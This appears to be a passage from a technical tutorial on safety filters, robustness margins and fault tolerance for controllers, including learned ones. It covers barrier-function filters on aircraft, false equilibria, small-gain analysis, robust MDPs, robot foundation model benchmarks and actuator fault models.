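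In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot tried to bank into restricted airspace for about 30 seconds while the filter held the jet parallel to the airspace boundary at a roll angle of 75 degrees. The longest test shown lasted ten minutes and combined all three kinds of limit.

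The g-force limit was less successful. Singletary and colleagues set a range of 0.2 to 4 g and enforced it by clipping the command, assuming that the aircraft's response would lag behind the command but never overshoot it. The response did overshoot, and the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. They still report a 100% success rate for the test points and say that a margin on the command or a better actuator model would remove the violations.

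The main guarantee has the same gap because the filter's model treats the aircraft as a point mass with eight state variables, sets the angle of attack to zero and neglects wind. The theorem holds exactly for this model, but most of the evidence for the real jet comes from the flights.

A human pilot flew these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a barrier-function filter in simulation with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. The designers derived the filter from a simple model and tested it on a more detailed model of the X-62A, built from flight data and including time delays. With suitable tuning, the filter prevented a collision with an oncoming aircraft.

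### Smaller vehicles

On a smaller scale, Fisac and colleagues had a quadrotor learn its controller by reinforcement learning under a reachability filter. The quadrotor started from an uninformative policy and never crashed, even though the filter treated it as a point mass. In Singletary and colleagues' earlier tests, a piloted quadrotor with a Guardrails filter stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

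*Trustworthy Machine Learning for Controlled Dynamic Systems* (2023), a doctoral thesis, gives a reason to add a filter to ship controllers. Its reinforcement-learning controllers had a parameter for balancing path following against collision avoidance, but collisions still occurred on rare occasions. The thesis then develops a predictive filter, which can accept commands from any controller, for the autonomous ferry milliAmpere.

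### When the filter stops the system short of its goal

A filter changes the closed loop, so a stability proof for the original controller no longer applies once the filter intervenes. The filtered system can remain safe but never reach its goal.

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) proves that a common design combining a barrier function with a Lyapunov function V can create stable equilibria other than the intended one. At each step, a quadratic program computes a small command that must satisfy the barrier condition and should also make V decrease. The program can relax the second requirement, so if it cannot meet both, it gives up some or all of the decrease in V.

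In one example, a vehicle moves in a plane with velocity equal to its command. The goal is at (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is V(x) = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂². Vehicles that start near the top of the obstacle stop at its highest point, (0, 4.5). A vehicle that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, also fails to reach the goal.

At (0, 4.5), V is about 10.1. The direct path to the goal leads through the obstacle, and any path around it first raises V to about 12.2. The program checks only for a decrease at the current step, so it commands zero velocity. A slight sideways push raises V, and the controller brings the vehicle back. The false equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable, with its own region of attraction.

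The trap depends on the shape of V. At (0, 4.5), the contour of V curves twice as sharply as the edge of the obstacle. With the rounder function V(x) = 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₂², the contour would be flatter than the edge. The vehicle could still stop at exactly that point, but any sideways push, however small, would send it round the obstacle to the goal.

A filter can also make a system diverge. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, study systems with two state variables, a stable linear controller and one straight-line constraint. One of their cases, with position p, velocity v and filter correction u, is

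ṗ = v and v̇ = −p − 0.2v + u, with the constraint v ≥ 0.5p − 1

Without the filter, u is zero and the system is a damped oscillator that settles at zero from every starting state. With the constraint, any safe state with p above 2 must have a positive velocity, so p increases, which raises the minimum safe velocity further. From such a state, the constraint therefore makes p grow without limit under any controller that keeps the system safe.

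For states with p below 2, the filter's tuning affects whether the system returns to zero. Kiss and colleagues use α(h) = αh, where h is the margin to the constraint and the gain α sets how fast the system may approach the constraint. When α is 0.2, only trajectories that start inside a closed orbit return to zero. When α is about 0.296, this orbit reaches the false equilibrium at p = 2, v = 0. At higher gains the closed orbit disappears, but trajectories from some starting states still fail to return to zero.

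Kiss and colleagues also show that the problem cannot occur if motion along the constraint boundary naturally dies out. The filtered system is then stable from every starting state at every positive gain. In the case above, motion along the boundary instead grows at a rate of 0.5. For linear systems with more state variables, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives conditions for false equilibria, unbounded motion and global stability. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to several constraints and derives matrix inequalities that a computer can check to prove stability or boundedness.

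### Remedies for false equilibria

To prevent false equilibria, Reis and colleagues rotate V around the goal as the vehicle approaches the obstacle. A false equilibrium on the boundary requires the slopes of V and the barrier function to line up, and an extra constraint in the quadratic program prevents this. In their simulations, every trajectory that had been stuck then reached the goal. Their theorem rules out equilibria on the boundary if the barrier function is convex and there are enough independent actuators, but it does not prove convergence from every starting point. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria for a broader class of systems and proposes a different modification of the program.

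According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), changing either the original controller or the barrier function can also shrink the region from which the system ends up at a false equilibrium. But if the safe region has a hole, such as an obstacle, the best possible result is a single unstable false equilibrium. A vehicle passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, so under a continuous controller there must be a starting point in between from which it does neither. Noise will usually push a real vehicle off such a point.

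A proof that the filtered loop is stable still depends on the model. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) analyses how much error in the filter's correction the loop can tolerate before it loses stability. It notes that most research on robust filters instead examines whether the system stays safe despite model errors.

### Over-cautious filters

A filter that intervenes too often can make a good controller useless. In the running example, the barrier filter with α(r) = 0.1r cuts a command of +1 to 0.35 even at x = 0, where +1 could take the state no further than 1.1. Overestimating the disturbance also makes a filter intervene more. If the engineer assumes that w can reach 0.3, the safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 3.5. At x = 3, the filter replaces +1 with −0.4, whereas with the correct bound of 0.1 it would send 0.8.

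The US Air Force treats unnecessary interventions as a design fault. Air Combat Command quotes a requirement that Auto GCAS activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, where the jet also bobbed as control shifted between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing with a sharper handover, but the pilot would have had less control near the limit.

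### Controllers that come to rely on the filter

If a filter is active during training, the controller may receive no penalty for an unsafe proposal. The filter replaces the command, the plant stays safe and the reward reflects the safe outcome, so training does not discourage such proposals.

Suppose that in the running example training produces a controller that always proposes +1. With the filter and no disturbance, the state settles at 4.4. If the filter fails for a single step, the next state is 1.2 × 4.4 + 1 = 6.28, which violates the constraint. The same failure would not affect the trained controller u = −0.7x, although neither controller violates the constraint while the filter works.

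Designers can discourage a learned controller from relying on the safety filter by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a command. They can also test the controller in simulation with the filter switched off and, once the controller is in service, record how often and how strongly the filter intervenes. Similarly, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, the test director Tucker Hamilton warns that a pilot must not use the automatic ground collision avoidance system "as a crutch" and should fly as if it were not there.

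## Robustness as keeping a property under perturbation

Every guarantee for the running example so far assumes that the plant multiplies its state by exactly 1.2 at each step. The true factor may be 1.25, because an engineer measured it imprecisely or the plant has worn. A robustness claim states how far the plant can differ from the model before a guarantee fails.

### A property and an uncertainty set

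The claim names a property P, such as stability or safety, and an uncertainty set 𝓜, the collection of plants that the engineer considers possible. A controller π is robust if

P holds for the closed loop of π and M, for every plant M in 𝓜

Robustness requires a single controller that works for every plant in the set, which is stronger than requiring a working controller for each plant. In the running example without clipping, u = −θx stabilises a plant with growth factor a if θ lies between a − 1 and a + 1. Every a therefore has a stabilising θ, but a single θ can stabilise the plants across a whole range of a only if the range is less than 2 wide. For a wider range, a controller of this form would have to adjust θ during operation.

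The set can also contain lags that the model leaves out, or errors in sensor readings. Whether an uncertain quantity stays constant also matters. For example, the earlier two-variable loop, in which x₂ feeds into x₁ with a factor of 100, is stable, and so is its mirror image, in which x₁ feeds into x₂. But if the plant alternates between them, a state that starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 can reach x₁ = 10,000 in two steps.

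### The running example with an uncertain growth factor

We now replace 1.2 with a and keep the trained controller u = −0.7x, clipped at 1. Near zero, the undisturbed loop multiplies the state by a − 0.7 at each step, so a disturbance of up to 0.1 gives an ultimate bound of 0.1/(1.7 − a). When the actuator is at its limit, the state recovers under the worst disturbance only if its magnitude is below 0.9/(a − 1).

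| Growth factor a | Undisturbed factor near zero | Ultimate bound | Largest safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 6 (the whole constraint) |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1.63 | 0.93 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1.65 | 0.95 | None | None |
| 1.7 | 1 | None | None |

Without disturbances, local stability holds up to a = 1.7. With disturbances, the state stays bounded only until a reaches 1.63, where the ultimate bound meets the limit of recovery. The set |x| ≤ 4.5 is invariant only up to a = 1.2. The worst disturbance pushes a state that starts at 4.5 past the constraint at step 11 when a = 1.21 and at step 3 when a = 1.3. Safety for every a up to 1.3 therefore requires the smaller set |x| ≤ 3.

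The same set tolerates a different perturbation, sensor error, very well. The set |x| ≤ 4.5 remains invariant for any error η up to 3.07, because at the edge the controller still reads at least 1.43 and applies the full command.

### Other uses of the word

Some definitions require the perturbed system to satisfy a property P only if the nominal system does. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, define "robustness of safety" this way. Their model of a vehicle contains both its true speed and the speed the controller reads, with an equation that makes the two equal. To model an attack on the sensor, they delete the equation, so the reading can take any value. The system is robust if this deletion cannot affect whether the safety property holds.

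A system that is unsafe to begin with can meet this definition. The running example without a controller breaks its constraint whatever the sensor reports, so it is robust to sensor attacks in the conditional sense. The definition is still useful because an engineer may be able to prove that a sensor makes no difference to safety in a system too complicated for a full safety proof. If someone later proves the nominal system safe, the two results together show that the attacked system is safe too. Xiang and colleagues applied the method to models of an anti-lock braking system, an autonomous vehicle and the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system, MCAS.

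Robustness can also be a matter of degree. In *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023) measure the distance between the probability distributions of a system's data with and without a perturbation at each step. They call a program reliable if this distance stays small throughout, and adaptable if it is small again after a given time. For example, a drone is reliable if a gust barely moves it, and adaptable if it is blown off course but returns to its path soon enough. An algorithm estimates the distances from simulated runs, so the result is a statistical estimate, not a proof.

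The usual measure of robustness in the machine-learning sense is the Lipschitz constant L, which limits the change in a network's output to L times the change in its input. A controller that always outputs zero has L = 0, the best possible score, but leaves the running example unstable. The controller u = −0.1x also leaves it unstable, since the state still grows by 10% per step. Stabilising an unstable plant requires a minimum sensitivity from the controller. In this example, any controller that outputs zero at x = 0 and has L below 0.2 fails, because it removes less than the plant adds. The trained controller stabilises the plant with L = 0.7, seven times the sensitivity of u = −0.1x.

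### Gain and phase margins

The oldest measures of robustness describe how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. One of these, the gain margin, is the range of factors by which the command's actual effect can differ from its modeled effect while the loop stays stable. If the actuator in the running example delivers g times the command, the loop multiplies the state near zero by 1.2 − 0.7g. The loop is stable there when this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which holds for any g from 0.29 to 3.14.

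The phase margin measures how much delay the loop can tolerate. It is defined at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip round the loop with its size unchanged. The margin is the extra lag at that frequency, expressed as an angle, that would make the controller reinforce an oscillation instead of correcting it. In the running example, an oscillation at this frequency takes about 10 steps, so the margin of 56 degrees corresponds to a delay of 1.6 steps. The loop remains stable if the controller uses measurements that are one step old, but not two.

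Each margin assumes that nothing else changes. With a measurement one step old, the largest tolerable gain falls from 3.14 to 1.43. A gain of 1.5 is harmless alone and so is a one-step delay, but together they destabilise the loop. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, point out that a system with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable under an arbitrarily small change in both. They therefore use the disk margin, a number α that covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. In its symmetric form, it guarantees stability for gains between

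(2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α)

For the running example, α is about 1.03, so the guaranteed gains range from about 0.32 to 3.1. The disk also covers phase shifts of up to about 55 degrees, and smaller changes in gain and phase together.

Margins matter in practice because, as Junnarkar and colleagues note, they are part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations. Their training method gives a neural-network controller a chosen disk margin. After each reinforcement-learning step, a program tries to prove that the new network has this margin. If the proof fails, the program moves the network's parameters to a nearby point where the proof succeeds. Training therefore improves the reward only among controllers with a proven margin. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a flexible rod mounted on a cart.

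### Optimal control without a margin

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the optimal controller is automatically robust if it measures the whole state. It then has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and a gain margin of at least 6 decibels (a factor of two).

Usually, the controller has only some noisy measurements, so it estimates the state with a Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for this problem. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

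The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. The loop is unstable if the actuator's true gain, relative to the model, exceeds

1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + n)

Here q is the cost function's weight on the state, and n is the strength of the noise driving the plant. If q and n are both 1, the limit is 1.056, so an actuator 6% stronger than the model assumes destabilises the optimal loop. If both are 10,000, the limit is about 1.0001. Engineers had often raised q and n hoping to make a design less sensitive, but in this example raising them shrinks the margin almost to zero.

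This matters for learned controllers because reinforcement learning solves a more general version of the same problem when it maximises average reward from noisy measurements on a single model. Even perfect training therefore does not guarantee a margin, so engineers must design one in or test for it.

### The small-gain theorem and worst-case design

Margins describe a change in one place in the loop. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, covers any unknown component, including nonlinear and time-varying ones. A system's gain is the largest possible ratio of output signal size to input signal size. If two stable systems form a feedback loop and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable, because any signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

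To use the theorem, an engineer separates what is known from what is not. In the running example, write the growth factor as 1.2 + Δ. Near zero, the loop becomes

x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] + q[k], with q[k] = Δx[k]

The known part turns q into x, and its gain is 2, the sum of its responses to a single input of 1. The unknown part has gain |Δ|. The theorem guarantees stability if 2|Δ| is below 1, which means a must be between 0.7 and 1.7. The upper limit is exact. The lower limit is stricter than necessary because the theorem uses only the size of Δ, and a constant a can in fact fall to −0.3 before the loop becomes unstable.

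Worst-case design, or H-infinity control, turns this test into an objective by searching for the controller that minimises the largest gain from disturbances to errors. This also maximises the size of the unknown component that the loop can tolerate. For u = −θx, the gain is 1/(1 − |1.2 − θ|). Its minimum is 1, at θ = 1.2, compared with 2 for the trained controller. Local stability then holds up to a = 2.2 instead of 1.7.

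The improvement applies only to the uncertainty the designer specified. If the measurement is one step old, the new design, u = −1.2x, makes the loop oscillate with an amplitude that grows by about 10% per step, while the trained controller remains stable. The new design also leaves the safe set at a = 1.3 unchanged at |x| ≤ 3, because that limit comes from the actuator.

### What no linear controller can avoid

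This trade-off follows from a law that Hendrik Bode discovered. The sensitivity S(ω) measures what feedback does to a disturbance of frequency ω. Feedback suppresses the disturbance if |S| is below 1 and amplifies it if |S| is above 1. For a linear loop in continuous time, in which neither plant nor controller responds to arbitrarily high frequencies,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω over all positive frequencies = π × (sum of the plant's unstable growth rates)

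If both plant and controller are stable, the right-hand side is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires equal amplification at others. If the plant is unstable, amplification must exceed suppression. Stein compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

In discrete time, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is ln 1.2 for the running example under any stabilising linear controller. The trained controller has |S| = 0.4 for constant disturbances and 1.47 for disturbances that change sign at every step. The worst-case design has 0.2 and 2.2, respectively. It attenuates low-frequency disturbances more but amplifies high-frequency ones more, and a delay does the most damage at high frequencies.

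A physical loop follows its model only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, and the controller's reduction and amplification of sensitivity must both happen below it. The unstable X-29 aircraft had a growth rate of 6 per second, and its available bandwidth was limited to about 40 radians per second, mainly by its computers' sampling rate and the bending of its fuselage. For the performance its designers wanted, the integral requires |S| to reach at least 1.75 at some frequency. The best phase margin of a prototype design was 35 degrees, below the military specification of 45. Several teams looked for a controller that met the specification, but none existed, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption. Stein suggests that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

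The same integral constrains the sensitivity of a smooth neural network close to the equilibrium, where the network behaves like a linear controller. Better training can distribute the amplification more sensibly but cannot remove it.

### Neural networks inside the loop

The small-gain theorem applies to networks because a Lipschitz constant is a gain. Suppose the network computes −0.7x + e(x), where the error e is zero at the origin and has slope at most L. The loop is stable near zero if 2L is below 1, however large the network is. Engineers can estimate Lipschitz constants for very deep networks, so this test scales well.

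But one number leaves out a lot. If all we know is that the whole network has L = 0.7, it might compute −0.7x, which stabilises the plant, or +0.7x, which makes the state grow by 90% per step. A quadratic constraint keeps more of this information. In the running example, for |x| up to 4, the clipped command always lies between −0.25x and −0.7x. We can write this as

(u + 0.25x)(u + 0.7x) ≤ 0

To prove stability with V = x², we subtract three times the left-hand side from the change in V:

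(1.2x + u)² − x² − 3(u + 0.25x)(u + 0.7x) = −2u² − 0.45xu − 0.085x²

The right-hand side is negative unless x and u are both zero. Since the quantity we subtracted is never positive, V falls at every state within the range except zero. The proof covers every controller that satisfies the constraint, not just this one. The same approach works when 1.2 is replaced by any a below 1.25.

For a real network, the proof uses one such constraint per neuron. A ReLU or tanh neuron with input v has an output z between 0 and v, so z(v − z) ≥ 0. A program searches for V and the multipliers; the example had only one multiplier, 3. An integral quadratic constraint applies to sums over time instead of a single moment. It can describe delays, saturation and unmodelled dynamics, so one proof can cover both the plant uncertainty and the network. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with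 Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses these constraints to compute a robust region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop converges for every plant in the uncertainty set. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) extends the approach to controllers with memory that read only some measurements, and to guarantees about disturbances as well as stability.

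The full proof is hard to scale because its matrices grow with the total number of neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) summarises most of the network with Lipschitz bounds but keeps the detailed constraints that link its last layers to the plant. The size of the main condition then depends only on the widths of the last two layers. The small-gain test is a special case of this method, so the method can prove everything that the test can.

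Wang and colleagues also change the property they prove. Since biases in a network can shift or remove the equilibrium, they prove that pairs of trajectories approach each other. This limits how much a change in the disturbance can alter the motion. Trajectories that approach each other don't always settle at a point, and the paper gives a counterexample.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning often describes the plant as a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states s and commands u, and a probability for each next state s′. A robust Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with a set 𝒫 of possible ones and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

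maximise over policies the minimum over p in 𝒫 of E[ r[0] + γ r[1] + γ² r[2] + … ]

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". The decision maker judges a policy by its average outcome when the probabilities are known, but assumes the worst case when the probabilities are uncertain.

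The problem becomes easy if the worst case for each state and command is independent of all the others, a condition called (s,a)-rectangularity. A program can then find the value V of each state by repeating one update:

V(s) = max over u of min over p in 𝒫(s,u) of Σ p(s′)[ r(s,u,s′) + γV(s′) ]

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability has the same "max min" structure, but uses the margin to the constraint instead of the reward. Under this condition, there is an optimal policy that picks one fixed command in each state.

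Independence can make the policy too pessimistic. Suppose a robot must cross two patches of floor, one of which is wet, and nobody knows which. It crosses a dry patch with probability 0.9 and a wet one with probability 0.5, so its chance of success is 0.45 whichever patch is wet. A rectangular model uses the worst case for each patch separately, which means treating both as wet, and gives 0.25.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the probabilities for different commands in the same state depend on each other, and an efficient update still exists. Without any such structure, the problem is strongly NP-hard. The usual updates converge because each one shrinks the remaining error, but according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), no such updates exist in this case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field,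 also covers intermediate classes, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how often the probabilities can deviate from the model.

Even an exact solution guarantees only an average, so the designer has to add safety as a separate requirement.

### Tests of robot foundation models

Robot foundation models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They are far too large for the proofs above, so evidence about their robustness comes from tests. Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks.

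*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the robot's hardware and setup. It tested nine models in 881,500 simulated episodes, with 11 kinds of change at five levels of severity. For the eight models that ran every set of tasks, average success fell from 93.2% on the normal setup to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Only the mildest changes, such as twisting a camera by two degrees, left success within 5% of normal.

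The most damaging single condition at the second-highest level was a slower control loop. The models had trained at 20 commands per second, and at five per second average success fell to 15.3%. Cui and colleagues had predicted that control rate would matter little, and they attribute the result to overshoot. At 20 commands per second, the arm completes only about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to command nearly the largest movement allowed. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64%. The loop's gain almost quadruples while its measurements become less frequent. Separate margins for gain and delay do not cover this combination. Making commands 5% to 50% too strong or too weak lowered most models' success by only four to seven percentage points on average.

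The effect of noise also depended on where it entered the system. Noise in the arm position reported to the model had no measurable effect, probably because the models locate the arm from camera images. The same noise in the low-level controller that moves the arm reduced one model's success rate from 96% to 47% at an error of 2 cm.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) perturbed the camera images instead, and included 200 runs on a real robot arm. On a pick-and-place task, the model π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal runs but averaged only 15% success under four perturbations. It never succeeded when the external camera's image was black, although the arm's wrist camera still worked. When the external image was one planning cycle old, it succeeded in two of ten runs. On a simpler pushing task, the same delay made no difference. With ten runs per condition, the percentages are rough, but drops this large are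 hard to attribute to chance.

A high success rate under perturbation can also be misleading. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 93% of episodes when the benchmark hid the target object for some or all of the run. Success fell to 22% when another object was in the target's usual place and the target was nearby. The model seems to have partly memorised where objects tend to be, so hiding the target removed information it hardly used.

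### Training on randomised simulators

A common way to make a learned controller more robust is to vary the simulator during training. Before each run, a program randomly draws quantities such as mass, friction, delay or camera position from chosen ranges, so the controller must handle many plants to do well.

This training maximises the average reward over the simulated plants, whereas a robustness claim concerns the worst plant. Suppose one of 100 simulators of the running example has a one-step measurement delay. The controller u = −1.2x keeps the state smallest in the other 99 but is unstable in that one. Training may still select this controller, depending on how heavily the reward penalises the rare failure. Randomisation also provides no evidence about plants outside the chosen ranges.

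Cui and colleagues found that the benefit of training on varied scenes can be narrow. They compared two versions of the same network, one with extra training on the scenes of *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark with seven kinds of perturbation. The extra training raised success from 70% to 87% when the external camera was twisted and from 59% to 79% when it was moved. On all changes that the training had not covered, including changes to the wrist camera, the two versions differed by at most two percentage points. The choice of output helped more with one of these changes, a calibration error that rotated every movement. A model that commands absolute positions lost less than one percentage point, probably because each new command corrects the remaining error. Models that command relative movements can accumulate that error.

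Good performance on the standard tasks does not predict robustness either. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model that did best of six on unmodified tasks fell to 73.9% success under perturbations, while a model that had ranked below several others came first with 85.3%. The models did worst when the camera or the robot itself was changed, with average success of about 58% and 60% respectively.

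Moving from simulation to hardware adds differences that experimenters did not choose. In *LIBERO-VPro*, the model LaWAM succeeded in 98.5% of normal simulated episodes but only 80% of normal runs on the real arm. However, the real tasks were different and there were few runs. π0.5 showed no such drop. Neither this benchmark nor *LIBERO-RIG* compared randomised and ordinary training on hardware, so their results cannot show how much randomisation helps transfer.

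### The gap between model and plant

The proofs in the preceding sections cover only the modelled dynamics, so the main threat to them is a difference between the model and the plant. In the running example, an error of 0.05 in the growth factor reduces the true safe set from 4.5 to 3.6.

Better modelling cannot remove the gap entirely. The X-29's fuselage began to bend at about seven cycles per second, but Stein notes that the frequency, shape and damping of this motion change with fuel load and manoeuvres. No single model could be right throughout a flight, so engineers give the verifier a set of models. If only a few numbers are uncertain, they can treat each one as another dimension of the box, so that the verifier checks the condition for every state and every value of a between 1.1 and 1.3 at once. This shrinks the proven region and requires more boxes.

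The set must contain the real plant, and data can help establish this. Earlier, one measurement at x = 2 showed that a lay between 1.175 and 1.275, which made |x| ≤ 3.27 safe. Since the disturbance is at most 0.1, a measurement at state x determines a to within 0.1/|x|. The engineer can now let the state reach 3.2, inside the proven set, and measure again. If the new estimate of a is 1.2, then a is at most 1.231 and the safe set grows to |x| ≤ 3.89. The plant stays in a region already proved safe throughout this process.

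This argument replaces an assumption about a with an assumption about w. Suppose the engineer believes the disturbance never exceeds 0.05, but it can reach 0.1. At x = 2 with no command, a disturbance of −0.1 gives a next state of 2.3. The engineer concludes that a is at most 1.175 and that |x| ≤ 5.4 is safe, but the true limit is 4.5. The calculation also assumes that the plant is linear and doesn't change after the measurements. For a nonlinear plant, data limit the error only near the measured states, unless the engineer knows how quickly the dynamics can vary between them.

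It is easier to refute an uncertainty set with data than to confirm it. If a lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and the disturbance is at most 0.1 in magnitude, a state of 3 with no command must lead to a next state between 3.2 and 4.0. A single measurement of 4.1 proves that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but even a thousand measurements inside the range would not prove them correct.

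## Fault tolerance when sensors or actuators fail

In the running example, the gain margin keeps the loop stable near zero as long as the actuator delivers at least 29% of each command. If the actuator delivers nothing, no gain margin is enough, because the plant is unstable and the controller can no longer influence it. The system then needs other equipment or a less ambitious goal.

### Faults, failures and diagnosis

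The International Federation of Automatic Control's standard vocabulary, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its usual condition, such as a motor delivering half its torque. A failure is a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function, as when the motor burns out.

Fault diagnosis consists of detection, isolation and identification. Detection determines whether a fault is present and when it appeared, isolation finds its kind and location, and identification finds its size and how it changes over time. Most methods use residuals, the differences between the measurements and the predictions of a model of the healthy plant.

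Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, sort faults by location into actuator, sensor and component faults. Component faults are changes in the plant itself, often from structural damage, and are the hardest to handle because they are so varied. Faults also differ in timing. An abrupt fault, such as a broken wire, can require an immediate response, while an incipient fault, such as wear, is less severe at first but harder to detect. Intermittent faults come and go.

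### Which property survives

A claim of fault tolerance has this form:

*For every fault f in a set F, and whenever f occurs, the closed loop satisfies the property P_f.*

P_f can be the property the healthy system satisfies, or a weaker one that the designer states in advance. The words "whenever f occurs" make the claim demanding, because the fault can occur in any state the healthy loop visits, and the faulty system must be able to satisfy P_f from each of those states.

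A quadrotor that has lost a rotor can often stay in the air if its controller gives up control of yaw, the direction in which the vehicle points. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) cites several recovery methods of this kind. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists one by Freddi and colleagues that kept a constantly turning vehicle in flight for 300 seconds. Fault tolerance in this weaker sense requires only that the vehicle stay airborne and level enough to steer, not that it point where the pilot wants.

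Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar (2010), in *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, include the weaker property in the specification. Their robot's main processor sometimes fails to receive sensor measurements, and the specification requires the robot to slow down or stop when too few arrive. A program then constructs a controller that provably meets the specification on a model of the robot, up to a precision the designer chooses.

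Computer scientists grade fault tolerance by what the system keeps.

| Grade | Does the system keep its constraints? | Does it return to normal operation? | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | Not necessarily | A brake locks the state at 3 |
| Non-masking | Not necessarily | Yes | The state breaks a constraint, then returns to near zero |
| Masking | Yes | Yes | A spare actuator takes over in time |

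*Stabilization and Fault-Tolerance in Presence of Unchangeable Environment Actions* (Roohitavaf and Kulkarni, 2015) formally defines two grades of fault tolerance, fail-safe and masking. It models a fault as a set of extra transitions between states, which can push the system out of its set of normal states, S. The fault span is a larger set that contains every state the system can then reach. A fail-safe system makes no forbidden transition even when faults occur. A masking system must also return to S whenever it leaves.

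These definitions assume that faults eventually stop, since otherwise the system might never have time to recover. A permanent failure still fits this assumption, because it happens once and the system's state then includes the broken part. The physical environment, however, never stops affecting the system. Roohitavaf and Kulkarni give the example of a pressure cooker on constant heat. If the vent sticks, the pressure rises to 6, where a second valve opens and brings it below 4. The heat causes the danger, but it also raises the pressure to the level that opens the valve. If the heat were modeled as a fault, it could stop before the valve opened, so one could not prove that the cooker recovers.

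### How a fault differs from uncertainty

A partial loss of effectiveness is mathematically one more uncertain parameter, so a robust controller tolerates many mild faults without special design. Severe faults change the structure of the system by removing an input or a measurement. They can also link motions that were independent. Verhaegen and colleagues note that engineers usually design separate controllers for an aircraft's longitudinal and lateral motion, which barely affect each other in a healthy aircraft. Some faults make these motions affect each other, so the two controllers no longer work independently.

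An uncertain parameter is present from the start, so the designer can choose operating limits that allow for it, whereas a fault occurs during operation. For a while the controller does not account for the fault, and the plant may already be beyond recovery by the time the diagnosis is complete.

### Models of actuator and sensor faults

Verhaegen and colleagues describe most actuator and sensor faults with a multiplicative model. For one actuator and one sensor it is

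u_f = σu + (1 − σ)ū

y_f = σ_s y + (1 − σ_s)ȳ

Here u is the command and u_f is what the actuator delivers. The actuator effectiveness σ is 1 for a healthy actuator and 0 for one that has failed completely. At σ = 0 the actuator delivers ū, which the controller cannot change. This ū is zero for a dead motor, and for a jammed rudder it is the force the rudder produces in its stuck position. In a system with several actuators, each has its own σ. The sensor model works in the same way, with ȳ as the reading of a sensor that no longer responds at all to the measured quantity.

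The alternative is an additive model, which adds a fault signal f to the dynamics or the measurement. It suits a sensor bias, y_f = y + b, and can also represent component faults. It suits a weakened actuator less well, because when ū is zero the fault signal is −(1 − σ)u, which changes with the command. Recent work on learned controllers often combines the two models, giving each actuator a scale factor and an offset.

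### Why losing half an actuator can destabilise a loop

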